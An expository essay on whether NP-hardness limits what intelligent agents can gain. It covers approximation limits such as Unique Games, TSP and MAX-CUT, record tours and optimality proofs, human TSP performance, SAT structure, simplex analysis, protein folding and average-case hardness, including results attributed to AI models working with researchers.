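On 6 October OpenAI published a proof of the full conjecture by an unreleased internal model. The *OpenAI Math Collection* states that for every fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, an efficient translation turns 3-SAT formulas into unique games with a fixed number of labels. If the formula is satisfiable, at least a 1 − ε fraction of the game's rules can hold at once, and otherwise at most a δ fraction can.

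The Unique Games proof has a version in Lean. A Lean check certifies only the statement written in Lean, which is not always the main theorem of the accompanying paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) finds that the Lean code for around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems doesn't state the main result. The Unique Games proof isn't one of these cases. Its Lean version covers the full statement and also proves the PCP theorem and Håstad's theorem on equations, according to Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026).

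The proof has been easier for computers to check than for people to understand. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its new error-correcting code "some alien craziness". A month later, the theorist Bill Gasarch mentioned a chapter on the conjecture in his new book and corrected himself to "Theorem" (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel to Garey*).

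It is now certain that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can beat the 0.878 guarantee for MAX-CUT by any fixed amount. Under the same assumption, the best efficient guarantee for every problem about satisfying as many constraints of a fixed kind as possible now comes from a standard form of semidefinite programming, which Prasad Raghavendra showed in 2008 would follow from the unique games conjecture. For vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points that touch every connection, repeatedly picking both ends of any untouched connection uses at most twice as many points as necessary, and guaranteeing a fixed factor below 2 is NP-hard. OpenAI's model also proved the limits for MAX-CUT and vertex cover directly, without unique games. More specialised results that assumed the conjecture now have a firm basis too, such as the limits for networks with few connections per point in *Optimal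 Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026).

Computational Complexity judged that none of the results of 6 October bring a proof of P ≠ NP closer. NP-hardness also doesn't determine how much time a better guarantee would take. In 2010, Arora, Boaz Barak and Steurer found an algorithm for unique games whose running time is 2 to the power of n^c, where c is small and shrinks as ε does. The 0.878 limit holds for efficient methods, but the Unique Games theorem doesn't show that exceeding it takes 2ⁿ steps.

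### Half a century of bounds for tours

The limit is still unknown for the travelling salesman problem with the triangle inequality. In 1976, Nicos Christofides found a method with a ratio of 3/2. It starts with the shortest set of roads that connects all the cities. This set is shorter than the best tour, because removing one road from a tour still leaves all the cities connected. Some cities have an odd number of these roads, so a traveller can't drive every road exactly once and return to the start. The method fixes this by joining those cities in pairs, keeping the total length of the added roads as short as possible, which adds at most half the length of the best tour. The traveller can then drive every road once, and can skip cities already visited without lengthening the trip.

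Nobody improved on this ratio for 44 years. In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered it to 3/2 minus about 10⁻³⁶. Their method picks the connecting roads at random, from a distribution that slightly reduces the distance needed to pair up the odd cities. If the best tour were a million kilometres long, the guarantee would improve by about a trillionth of the width of a proton. Leonid Gurvits, Klein and Jonathan Leake have since raised the gain to about 10⁻³⁴. *Approximating the Rural Postman Problem below 3/2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the technique to a postman who must walk along certain streets, again with a proved gain of only slightly more than 10⁻³⁶.

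These numbers reflect the proof more than the method, because the analysis has to bound a long chain of small savings from below and may greatly underestimate them. Researchers have made much larger gains when the distances have more structure. In the graphic version, the distance between two points is the number of connections on the shortest path between them. There the ratio fell from 3/2 to 1.461, then to 1.444 and 1.4, within about a year around 2011. It did not improve again for 14 years, until *Approximating Graphic TSP by b-Matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) reached 89/64, or about 1.391. Theorists have long conjectured that 4/3 is possible, but nobody has proved this even for the graphic version.

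The lower bounds from hardness results are still far below the best known guarantee. In 1999 theorists knew only that, for tours with the triangle inequality, guaranteeing a ratio under 5381/5380 was NP-hard. Several improvements have since raised that bound to 111/110. The best possible efficient guarantee could therefore be anywhere from less than 1 per cent above the shortest tour to almost 50 per cent, which is the best known now.

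### Hardness bounds found by AI

The bound of 111/110 comes from Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*. They searched for gadgets using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to get a better score. Gadgets are the small networks that replace single equations when translating Håstad's equations into another problem. A good gadget makes the penalty for a violated equation as large as possible relative to everything else. The previous bound was 117/116, so the new gadget raised the proven minimum excess from 0.86 to 0.91 per cent.

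The same work covers MAX-3-CUT and MAX-4-CUT, the versions of MAX-CUT with three and four groups of points. For four groups, the ratio that is NP-hard to beat fell from 0.9883 to 0.987. For three groups, the new gadgets gave 0.965, which is weaker than the 16/17 (about 0.941) that other theorists had proved by a different method. The time needed to check a gadget grows exponentially with its number of points, and the largest gadget had 19. AlphaEvolve also rewrote the checking program to run about 10,000 times faster, which allowed a search over larger gadgets.

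A new idea then improved the bounds more than the larger search had. *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for MAX-3-CUT* (Ni, November 2026) lowered them to 27/29 (0.931) for three groups and 45/47 (0.957) for four, more than tripling the distance between the four-group bound and 1. Anthropic's Claude proposed the main ideas, ran the searches and drafted the paper under Ni's direction. The equations involve remainders after division by 3, and replacing every value by its negative turns an equation that requires remainder 1 into one that requires remainder 2. A single small gadget with one extra point can therefore serve both kinds, whereas earlier gadgets were large and wasteful. Ni also proved that this kind of analysis cannot give a bound below 27/29 for three groups with any gadgets for these equations.

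For three groups, though, a stronger bound already existed. The best known efficient method has a ratio of about 0.836, which Ni notes is optimal if the Unique Games Conjecture holds. OpenAI had proved the conjecture a month earlier, so guaranteeing a higher ratio is NP-hard. Ni's argument, however, is short enough to check by hand.

Liu and colleagues, with help from GPT 5.6, improved both sides of one problem. They studied tours where a detour through a third city is always longer than the direct route by at least a certain proportion. This is true, for example, of a map where the longest distance between cities exceeds the shortest by at most 20 per cent. Any tour of such a map is within 20 per cent of the best. The old guarantee was a tour within about 17 per cent of the best, and they reduced that to 10 per cent.

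### Guarantees that no agent can improve

If P ≠ NP, Goemans and Williamson's 1994 method has the best possible efficient guarantee for MAX-CUT. The greedy method is essentially unbeatable for set cover, and so is random guessing, on average, for MAX-3SAT. No efficient method can raise these guarantees by a fixed amount, however intelligent the agent that designs it. By this measure the first claim is false, because people have already used up the room for improvement. The reply that answers can still get slightly better is also wrong, because the guarantee doesn't improve at all.

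The reply also fails for clique, but for a different reason. With clique, an agent may still have nearly everything left to gain, whereas diminishing returns suggest that it is approaching the best answer. No efficient method can guarantee getting the rest, and this is the closest that theorems come to Walsh's remark that some problems defeat even approximate methods.

But all these limits concern the worst instance. They show that every efficient method does badly on some instances, and the proofs use instances translated from elaborate checks, which a delivery firm would not meet in practice. Practical programs, for example, find tours much shorter than 3/2 times the shortest length. An agent can also sometimes prove that its answer to a particular instance is much better than the general guarantee. For the ring of five points, the arrows score 4.52, so no cut can contain more than 4.52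 connections. Since the number of connections must be whole, a cut with four is the best possible. On larger instances, the difference between such a bound and the answer found gives an optimality gap, the percentage by which that answer may still fall short.

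## The travelling salesman problem: measured gains in tour length

Practical programs find tours on road maps that are within a small fraction of one per cent of the shortest, although the best guarantee from an efficient algorithm for such distances allows tours almost 50 per cent too long. William Cook, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, and his colleagues have published record tours for more than twenty years, along with bounds on how much shorter a tour could be. Few other NP-hard problems have such a long record of improving solutions.

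### Finding a tour and bounding it from below

The leading program for finding tours is LKH, by the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun, which builds on a method by Brian Kernighan and Shen Lin. It starts with a tour, removes a few links, reconnects the pieces differently and keeps the change if the tour gets shorter. Exchanging two links is enough to remove a crossing on a flat map. LKH also tries larger exchanges, such as four links, as de Ruiter (2022) explains in *Record-handelsreizigersprobleem*. With a few hundred cities, it often finds an optimal tour, according to Ammann, Ostermann and colleagues (2024) in *A Speed-Up for Helsgaun's TSP Heuristic by Relaxing the Positive Gain Criterion*.

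On larger maps, LKH can get stuck on a tour that no small exchange improves. Merging several good tours of the same map often helps. These tours share most of their links, so a program can keep those and look for the best combination where the tours differ.

None of this shows how short a tour could be. To find a lower limit, Cook's team uses linear programming, an efficient way to minimise a weighted sum under rules about other weighted sums. Each link between two cities gets a value from 0 to 1, where a real tour would have 1 for the links it uses and 0 for the rest. The program minimises the sum of each link's length times its value. One rule is that the values of the links at each city add up to 2, because a tour arrives once and leaves once. Every tour obeys this rule, so no tour can be shorter than the minimum, but the minimum may be far too low. For example, if six cities form two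 distant triangles, two separate loops also obey the rule. A second rule excludes such loops by requiring the values of the links between any group of cities and the rest to add up to at least 2. The cutting-plane method keeps adding rules that every tour obeys and the current solution breaks, which gradually raises the minimum.

When new rules no longer help much, the team's program, Concorde, splits the problem into two cases. The University of Waterloo's *konbini40426 Computation* gives an example with 40,426 Japanese convenience stores. The best tour found took 35,578,434 seconds, and the lower bound was 4,147 seconds less. In the solution behind that bound, the links leaving one group of stores added up to 2.8. A tour crosses the boundary of a group an even number of times, so the true total is either 2 or at least 4. Concorde computed a bound for each case, and the lower of the two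 was 1,526 seconds below the tour. It can split each case again, and once the bounds rule out a shorter tour in every case, the best tour found is optimal.

### Twenty-two years of the World TSP

The goal of the World TSP (travelling salesman problem) is to find the shortest tour of 1,904,711 places, from large cities to research bases in Antarctica. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists the record tours since June 2003, when the best was 7,518,425,642 metres long. The gaps below all use the best lower bound, found using Concorde in 2007.

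| Period | Metres saved | Metres saved per year | Largest possible gap at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2003 to November 2008 | 2,478,131 | 451,000 | 0.0496% |
| November 2008 to October 2011 | 169,323 | 58,000 | 0.0474% |
| October 2011 to June 2020 | 7,604 | 880 | 0.0473% |
| June 2020 to February 2021 | 14,628 | 22,000 | 0.0471% |
| February 2021 to October 2025 | 44 | 9 | 0.0471% |

Together, the records shortened the tour by about 2,670 kilometres out of 7.5 million, or 0.036 per cent, and 93 per cent of that reduction came in the first five and a half years. This matches the pattern predicted in the reply.

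The exception is February 2021, when Xavier Clarist improved his own record by 3,298 metres and Helsgaun, starting LKH from Clarist's tour, saved another 11,330 four days later. Together they gained almost twice as much as everyone had in the nearly nine years to June 2020. Extrapolating from those years would have given an expected gain of about 570 metres. Yuichi Nagata also built on someone else's work to set the current record in October 2025, saving 44 metres by adding the 2021 tour to a collection that his own program was recombining.

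Elapsed years are a poor measure of effort, since people may have lost interest in the World TSP after 2011. Helsgaun worked more steadily on a tour of 136,606,128 stars. The University of Waterloo's *StarHorse 1* reports that he kept two or three processor cores running for over three years, with small gains almost every day. By December 2023 he had shortened the tour by 0.005 per cent.

The World TSP tour is at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest possible tour, and the true excess may be smaller because the lower bound may be too low. On other maps, most of the gap came from the bound. A good cycling tour of Dutch monuments was 1,983 metres longer than the first strong bound found by Cook's team. By de Ruiter's figures, the tour was 316 metres too long and the bound 1,667 metres too low. The University of Waterloo's *UK49687* describes a tour of 49,687 British pubs that was already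 optimal when the gap was 7.5 kilometres. The same page gives a gap of 0.0024 per cent for a tour of 2,079,471 stars, slightly more points than in the World TSP. The University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* now gives 0.0007 per cent, and more than three-quarters of that reduction came from a better bound. The World TSP tour is therefore probably much closer to optimal than 0.0471 per cent, though nobody knows the exact figure.

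The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* gives the shortest possible length for an instance from chip design at Bell Laboratories, so it is possible to calculate how much longer each past record was. David Johnson's 1991 tour was 0.092 per cent too long. The University of Waterloo lists 14 further records, the last of which reached the optimum in May 2004. Half of the total saving came from a single record in October 1998, the first set by a new program called LKH, but even that gain was less than 0.05 per cent.

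### What a proof of optimality costs

The largest road-map problem with a tour proven to be the shortest covers 81,998 bars in South Korea, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998*. Cook sent Helsgaun the table of walking times on 10 December 2024. The university's *korea81998 Computation* reports that within an hour Helsgaun had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds, or about 178 days. The next day he merged 47 LKH tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds, which was 3 hours and 50 minutes (0.09 per cent) shorter.

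That tour was optimal, but proving it took until March 2025 and about 44 CPU-years (one processor core running for 44 years). The work after the second day made no difference to someone who only wanted to visit the bars. By 14 December, Cook's team was already confident that the tour was very close to optimal, because three independent runs had produced the same length.

Proving that a tour is optimal also brings diminishing returns. The University of Waterloo reports that, for a tour of 24,978 Swedish cities, cutting planes alone reduced the gap between the tour's length and the proven lower bound to 0.0241 per cent. Four rounds of splitting the problem, with about 30,000 subproblems, reduced the gap to 0.0016 per cent. Closing the rest took a fifth round with 167,263 subproblems. The whole computation used about 85 CPU-years and proved that the tour LKH had found beforehand was optimal.

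The Korean proof was cheaper than proofs for several smaller maps:

| Stops | Year solved | Subproblems | CPU-years for the search | CPU-years in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 178.7 | 231 |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 200.6 | 250 |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 90.0 | 97 |
| 40,426 Japanese stores | 2024 | 113,651 | 23.4 | 43 |
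| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 10.2 | 44 |

For the Korean map, the team spent more time on each decision than before. It ran the cutting-plane method for longer before splitting the problem. At each split, it tried 16 ways of dividing the problem and computed bounds for both halves of each before choosing one. It also kept looking for new rules within every subproblem. A subproblem took about 42 hours of processor time on average, compared with two hours for the Dutch monuments, but there were 182 times fewer of them. Careful choices can save this much work because every subproblem that remains open splits in two again, which multiplies the effect of a bad early split.

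One success doesn't show that the new strategy is always this much better. Cook says it may have been lucky on this map, and his team doesn't have the resources to solve the same huge instance repeatedly with different strategies. But the result fits the group's prediction, written after the Swedish tour, that progress would depend much more on better algorithms than on better hardware.

Better algorithms have also let people solve much larger instances exactly. George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson solved an instance with 49 American cities in 1954, and the record was 120 cities in 1977, as de Ruiter notes. By 2006 the record was the 85,900-point instance from Bell Laboratories, whose proof took about 136 CPU-years according to the University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*. The largest solved instance on Cook's list of star tours has 119,614 points.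 The method that builds up from small groups of cities works for any distances, but it can handle only 54 cities in 10²⁰ steps. Assuming a few billion steps a second, the Korean proof took fewer than 10¹⁹ steps and covered about 1,500 times as many stops.

### How close people come by eye

Most of these gains are tiny compared with the gap between an ordinary person's tour and the shortest one, and even that gap is modest. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) describes two experiments from 1996 in which people had at most five minutes to draw a tour on each map. In the first, 45 people drew tours of 10 points that were on average 3.8 per cent longer than the shortest. In the second, 20 people drew tours of 20 points that were on average 6.3 per cent longer. For each of six new 10-point maps, somebody found the optimal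 tour. Always going to the nearest unvisited point gave tours that were on average 6.0 per cent longer than the shortest with 10 points and 11.5 per cent longer with 20.

Best (2005), in *A Model of Fast Human Performance on a Computationally Hard Problem*, gave people the same maps and found excesses of 2.7 and 8.2 per cent. He also tested whether practice helped. On a repeated set of random 20-point maps, the average excess fell from 4.1 to 3.1 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

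In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, Dry, Lee and colleagues had 40 people each solve twelve maps, with 10, 20 and so on up to 120 points, without a time limit. The average excess rose with the number of points up to about 70, then levelled off at around 11 per cent. The true excess may be slightly higher, because they compared these tours with the results of a heuristic, which may not have been optimal. The time people took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points, by about 1.7 seconds per point.

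A tour that is 11 per cent longer than the shortest possible one can be shortened by at most about 10 per cent. On maps like these, nobody could improve on the average participant's tour by more than that, though the average participant spent only a few minutes on each map. How much a 10 per cent saving matters depends on who has to drive the tour. If the same trends held for the 81,998 Korean bars, which nobody has tested, a person would need about 39 hours to draw a tour, and it would be almost 20 days too long. Helsgaun's first tour was less than four hours too long, so an even more capable agent could have shortened it by less than four hours.

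People seem to be good at finding short tours, though, and not at hard problems in general. In *Optimizing and “Pessimizing”*, Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006) asked people for the longest tour instead of the shortest. The participants did significantly worse, and worse than a simple program that always went to the farthest remaining point. In *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes* (Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues, 2026), each map had 50 cities, half in one colour and half in another, and moving between colours added a penalty. People could no longer rely on the map alone, and their excesses ranged from 3 to 32 per cent.

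### Maps are among the easier instances

Geography helps programs as well as people, because good tours on a map consist mostly of short links between neighbours. A program can therefore ignore nearly all the other links and improve one region without disturbing the rest. This works even for 1.33 billion stars, where the best tour found is at most 0.38 per cent longer than the shortest possible, according to the University of Waterloo.

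The number of points is a poor guide to difficulty. Cook's team found a map of 109,399 stars much easier to solve than the 49,687 pubs. In solver tests from 1999 listed by the University of Waterloo, one instance with 2,392 points took 117 seconds and another with 2,103 points took 129 days. Many points of the large chip instance lie on straight lines, which probably made it easier than its size suggests. People also choose which instances to attempt, and Cook's team limited its first pub tour to about 25,000 stops because it estimated that its algorithms could handle no more.

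If the distances can be any numbers, a tour may not have useful neighbourhoods. The gaps of hundredths of a per cent therefore apply to problems involving roads, chips and stars, and are no reason to expect similar gaps on every NP-hard problem.

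## When problems that are hard in the worst case are easy in practice

Chip designers routinely run SAT solvers on formulas with millions of variables, yet the same solvers can fail on a random formula with a thousand. Worst-case bounds based on the number of variables don't distinguish the easy formulas from the hard ones.

Both claims can therefore be wrong about the instances that agents actually meet. An agent may have almost no room left for improvement on those instances, even though the problem has far harder ones. Or one discovery about their structure may bring a much larger gain than the worst-case formulas imply.

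### Structure in industrial formulas

A formula that describes a chip reflects the chip's layout, so if only a few wires connect two parts of the chip, only a few conditions link their variables. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) reports that the variables in industrial formulas fall into clear clusters of this kind, called communities, and that those in random formulas do not.

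Suppose a formula has 50 clusters of 20 variables, linked only through ten other variables. Once those ten have values, a program can solve each cluster separately. There are 1,024 combinations for the ten and about a million for each cluster, so the program checks at most 54 billion combinations, which takes under a minute at a billion a second. If it ignored the clusters, it would have 2¹⁰¹⁰ combinations to check.

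A formula with clusters can still be hard, however. Fifty unconnected copies of one hard formula form perfect communities, and solving them is at least as hard as solving the original. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that satisfiability stays NP-hard for formulas with good community structure, under a family of measures of that structure.

Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed backdoors as another explanation in 2003. A backdoor is a set of variables such that, once they have the right values, a simple, efficient method can work out the rest. In a logistics-planning formula with 6,783 variables, they found a backdoor of only 12. Anyone who knew which 12 would have to try at most 4,096 combinations of values. But there are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables from 6,783, so a solver can't try every set and has to come across a backdoor through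 rules of thumb, such as preferring variables that were recently involved in contradictions.

Small backdoors don't explain most of the success either. According to *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026), industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and their size is only weakly related to how long a modern solver takes. The solvers must be exploiting some structure to succeed, but nobody has a general account of what it is.

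### Random formulas near the threshold

Most random formulas are easy too, although they have no communities. Each condition in such a formula uses three variables picked at random, and a coin toss for each variable decides whether setting it to true or to false satisfies the condition. The difficulty depends on the ratio of conditions to variables. Nearly all large random formulas have a solution if the ratio is below about 4.27, and almost none do if it is above.

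A short calculation shows that the threshold can't be higher than 5.19. Any given set of values satisfies a random condition with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and r × n conditions has 2ⁿ × (7/8)^(r × n) solutions on average. Above r = 5.19, this average falls towards zero as n grows. Between 4.27 and 5.19, the average is large only because rare formulas have enormous numbers of solutions. Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina calculated the 4.27 threshold in 2002, using methods from the physics of disordered magnets.

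David Mitchell, Selman and Hector Levesque showed in 1992 that random formulas are hardest close to the threshold. Well below it, formulas have so many solutions that a solver soon finds one. Well above it, a few guesses usually produce a contradiction, so the solver can rule out large parts of the search early. Near the threshold of 4.27, the solver may have to fix many variables before it detects that an early guess was wrong.

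The physicists' work also led to an algorithm, survey propagation, that finds solutions to formulas with a million variables at a ratio of about 4.2. It can't show that a formula has no solution. Just above the threshold, solvers have proved this only for formulas with hundreds of variables, so there is still plenty of room to improve at proving that no solution exists, and much less at finding solutions.

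None of this applies to industrial formulas. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* notes that their difficulty has little to do with the ratio.

### Algorithms whose cost depends on one small quantity

A fixed-parameter algorithm confines the rapid growth in running time to a single quantity k, which may be small even when the instance is large. For an instance of size n, the running time is at most f(k) × nᶜ, where f can grow very fast but c is the same for every k.

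Vertex cover, the problem of finding out whether k points can touch every connection in a network, has a simple algorithm of this type. The algorithm picks any connection. At least one of its ends must be among the chosen points, so the algorithm tries each end in turn, deletes the connections that end touches and repeats. Each branch of the search stops after k choices, so there are at most 2ᵏ branches. For a network with a million points and a million connections, k = 20 takes about 10¹² steps, or 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. Trying every set of 20 points would mean checking about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets.

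An agent can therefore handle enormous networks if they all have small covers. Diminishing returns apply only to the cover size k, since doubling the computing power raises the largest k the agent can handle by one.

Nobody knows an algorithm like this for clique. The obvious way to find a clique of k people among n is to try roughly nᵏ groups, and the exponential time hypothesis implies that the exponent in any algorithm's running time must grow in proportion to k. The hypothesis is false, but *Computational Complexity* points out that its implications may still be true.

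The two problems differ in which quantity is small. If 20 people all know one another, then in a network that connects every two people who do *not* know each other, the rest of the population is a vertex cover. With a million people, that cover has 999,980 points, and an algorithm with 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁸⁰ branches is useless.

### Linear programming

Cook's team used linear programming to find lower bounds on tour lengths. Linear programming is not NP-hard unless P = NP, because Leonid Khachiyan found a polynomial-time method for it in 1979. An older method, simplex, takes exponential time in the worst case, but all the standard software still includes it.

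The rules of a linear program enclose a region with flat sides, and if there is a best value, it occurs at one of the region's corners. The simplex method starts at a corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one. Bach and Huiberts (2025) note in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that in practice the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the size of the program. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a distorted cube on which a standard version of the method visits every corner. With 100 variables and 200 rules, the cube has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

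Early explanations of the difference relied on random programs, which lack the structure of real ones. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, started from the worst case instead. In their model, an opponent picks any program, and then every number in the rules receives a small random error. The smoothed complexity is the average number of steps over these errors, for the worst possible program. They proved that for one version of simplex, it grows only polynomially with the size of the program and with 1/σ, where σ is the typical size of an error. The usual interpretation is that bad instances depend on precise numbers, so small errors usually make them easier to solve.

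The original bound was about d⁵⁵ × n⁸⁶ / σ³⁰ steps for d variables, n rules and errors of size σ. For a program the same size as the cube, with errors of about 0.01, that gives 10³⁶⁸ steps, vastly more than the cube has corners. Bach and Huiberts proved a bound that gives tens of millions, ignoring constant factors. In practice, such a program would usually take a few hundred steps.

In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) consider smoothed analysis an incomplete explanation. In most real programs, more than 99.9 per cent of the numbers in the rules are zero, and the random errors would change all of these zeros. If the errors change only the nonzero numbers, a version of the distorted cube still takes exponentially many steps under one well-known method for choosing the next corner. Real data can also be too sensitive for such errors. In one test program, random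 changes of 0.1 per cent to the untidy decimals in a single rule made the old solution violate that rule by 150 per cent on average.

Bach and colleagues therefore studied the software as well as the data. They read manuals and source code, talked to developers, and found that all the major solvers shift the limits in the rules by tiny random amounts. The solvers can do this because they accept answers that break a rule by about a millionth. If the model includes these shifts and the data is sensibly scaled, a simplex method takes polynomial time on average. The shifts, which the textbook version of the method leaves out, are therefore part of the reason the solvers are fast in practice.

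On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which means the number of arithmetic operations depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Khachiyan's method needs more operations when the numbers in the program have more digits. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear*, Kalai (2026) also lists a new polynomial-time algorithm for certain two-player games of chance.

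OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on the same day. In some regions, even the shortest route between two corners along the edges takes more than polynomially many moves, so no simplex method that goes exactly from corner to corner can be efficient on every program. Huiberts expects little practical effect. The smallest such region in OpenAI's construction has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real solvers shift the limits anyway.

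### Protein folding

The writer Ramez Naam argued that AI could not improve itself explosively because most interesting problems are too hard. In a passage Gwern quotes, Naam gives some important cases of protein folding as an example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Ken Dill's 1985 lattice model represents the chain as a string of beads on a grid, some water-repellent. The task is to fold the string so that as many water-repellent beads as possible are neighbours. In 1998, one team proved that this is NP-hard on flat grids, and another proved it for three-dimensional grids. A chain of 100 beads has more than 10⁶⁰ possible folds in three dimensions.

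AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program, nevertheless predicted most of the shapes in the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test held every two years. John Jumper and colleagues reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the backbone of the chain, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. In the 2024 round, the assessors found that the predictors had not missed the overall fold of any domain (a compact section of a protein). Predictions of whole proteins are less complete. In 2021, AlphaFold made high-confidence predictions for 58 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, though many of the others belong to stretches that have no fixed shape.

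The hardness proofs concern chains designed so that the best fold encodes the answer to another hard problem. A cell has no special way of solving such problems, and a chain like that would probably get stuck in a poor fold. Most random chains never settle into one shape, but natural proteins usually have to fold within seconds or minutes to be useful, so evolution has favoured chains that find their shape quickly.

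AlphaFold also uses information that the lattice problem doesn't provide. It learned from about 170,000 known structures, and it compares versions of a protein from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops considerably when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available.

### One large gain

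Progress in predicting protein structures doesn't look like steadily diminishing returns. In CASP's hardest category, the best team's median score was around 40 out of 100 in 2016, 59 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. A score of about 90 is roughly as accurate as an experiment, so after years of slow progress, two rounds took up most of the room for improvement. However intelligent the next agent is, it can't add many points to this score, although it may have much to discover about how proteins move and bind to one another.

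The NP-hardness proof did not show whether natural proteins had exploitable structure, or how close anyone was to finding it. Someone who knew of the proof and saw the 2016 scores could still easily have concluded that the problem was intractable.

Linear programming shows that a problem can leave much room for improvement even after someone has found an efficient method. Robert Bixby, who developed one of the leading solvers, estimated that better algorithms made the software about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, on top of the gain from faster computers. Such gains have a limit, because a program must at least read its input, but faster computers keep helping much more than they do with an exponential method.

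### Instances made to be hard

Cryptographers need instances with no structure an attacker could exploit, and NP-hardness doesn't provide them. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on an NP-hard problem, choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. Their lists contained a hidden pattern that let the owner decrypt messages quickly. In 1982 Adi Shamir broke the scheme by recovering enough of the pattern to decrypt messages.

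Encryption depends on average-case hardness. Every efficient method must fail on almost all instances generated in a specified way, and whoever generates an instance must know its solution. For example, a computer can multiply two random 1,024-bit primes almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

For some lattice problems, random instances are provably as hard as the worst ones. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that an efficient method for random instances of one such problem would yield an efficient method for all instances of another. But the second problem asks only for rough approximations and is probably not NP-hard, and nobody has proved that it is hard at all. One new idea can halve the strength of a lattice scheme that lacks a guarantee like Ajtai's, as happened with HAWK.

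### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that are consistent with what theorists can prove. He imagined a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Gauss by setting a problem Gauss can't solve and then showing the class the answer.

| World | What is true there | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something almost as useful | Nothing, because Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the class can check |
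| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but efficient methods solve almost all the instances that anyone can generate efficiently | Find a hard problem, but only by working about as long as Gauss needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Random instances can be hard, but nobody can generate hard ones together with their solutions | Defeat Gauss, but not show the answer |
| Minicrypt | Some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but public-key encryption is impossible | Defeat Gauss and show the answer |
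| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Share a secret with the other pupils while Gauss hears every word |

Most cryptographers assume that we live in Cryptomania, but nobody has proved it. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave Heuristica possible. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed in 2003 that one standard kind of argument almost certainly can't prove that if NP-complete problems are hard in the worst case, they are also hard on average.

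In Heuristica, the first claim would be true of NP-hard problems but would hardly matter in practice, because agents would almost never meet the hard instances. In Pessiland, Minicrypt and Cryptomania, an ordinary random process can produce instances that every efficient method fails on. Any agent that has to deal with such a process, or with an opponent who uses one, therefore has real room for improvement.

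Fortnow calls a more optimistic possibility Optiland. In a 2022 article, he argued that progress in AI was bringing most of the benefits of P = NP without making codes easy to break. In a reassessment published in Computational Complexity in November 2026, he admits that he hadn't imagined AI would find proofs of theorems within five years. Optiland isn't a sixth world in Impagliazzo's sense, because it depends on which instances people care about. Those instances could also be easy in Cryptomania, except for the ones that involve breaking codes.

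### Whether the theory has practical consequences

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a blog post, argues that complexity theory "does not say anything practical" about the limits of AI or human abilities, because an agent can exploit a regularity in the instance it has, use a heuristic, or avoid the problem. In the comments, one reader asks whether the explosion of possibilities might still limit intelligence. Another participant replies that people design engines and processors without trying every design, and that somebody who didn't know this might have guessed it was impossible. The same participant accepts that some codes will probably resist even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would matter to one with other ways of getting what it wants.

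Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, accuses complexity theorists of working on the mathematical puzzles that their definition of efficiency created and forgetting the practical problems behind it. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis is a good example, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every combination on any input that fits into a computer's memory.

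The same calculation also supports the other side. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow defended using unproven assumptions, including the strong form of the hypothesis. He thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon, and that they therefore pointed to extremely hard problems. The strong form turned out to be false ten years later, but it was still a reasonable guide to what solvers can do in practice, because no formula of usable size has become easier to solve.

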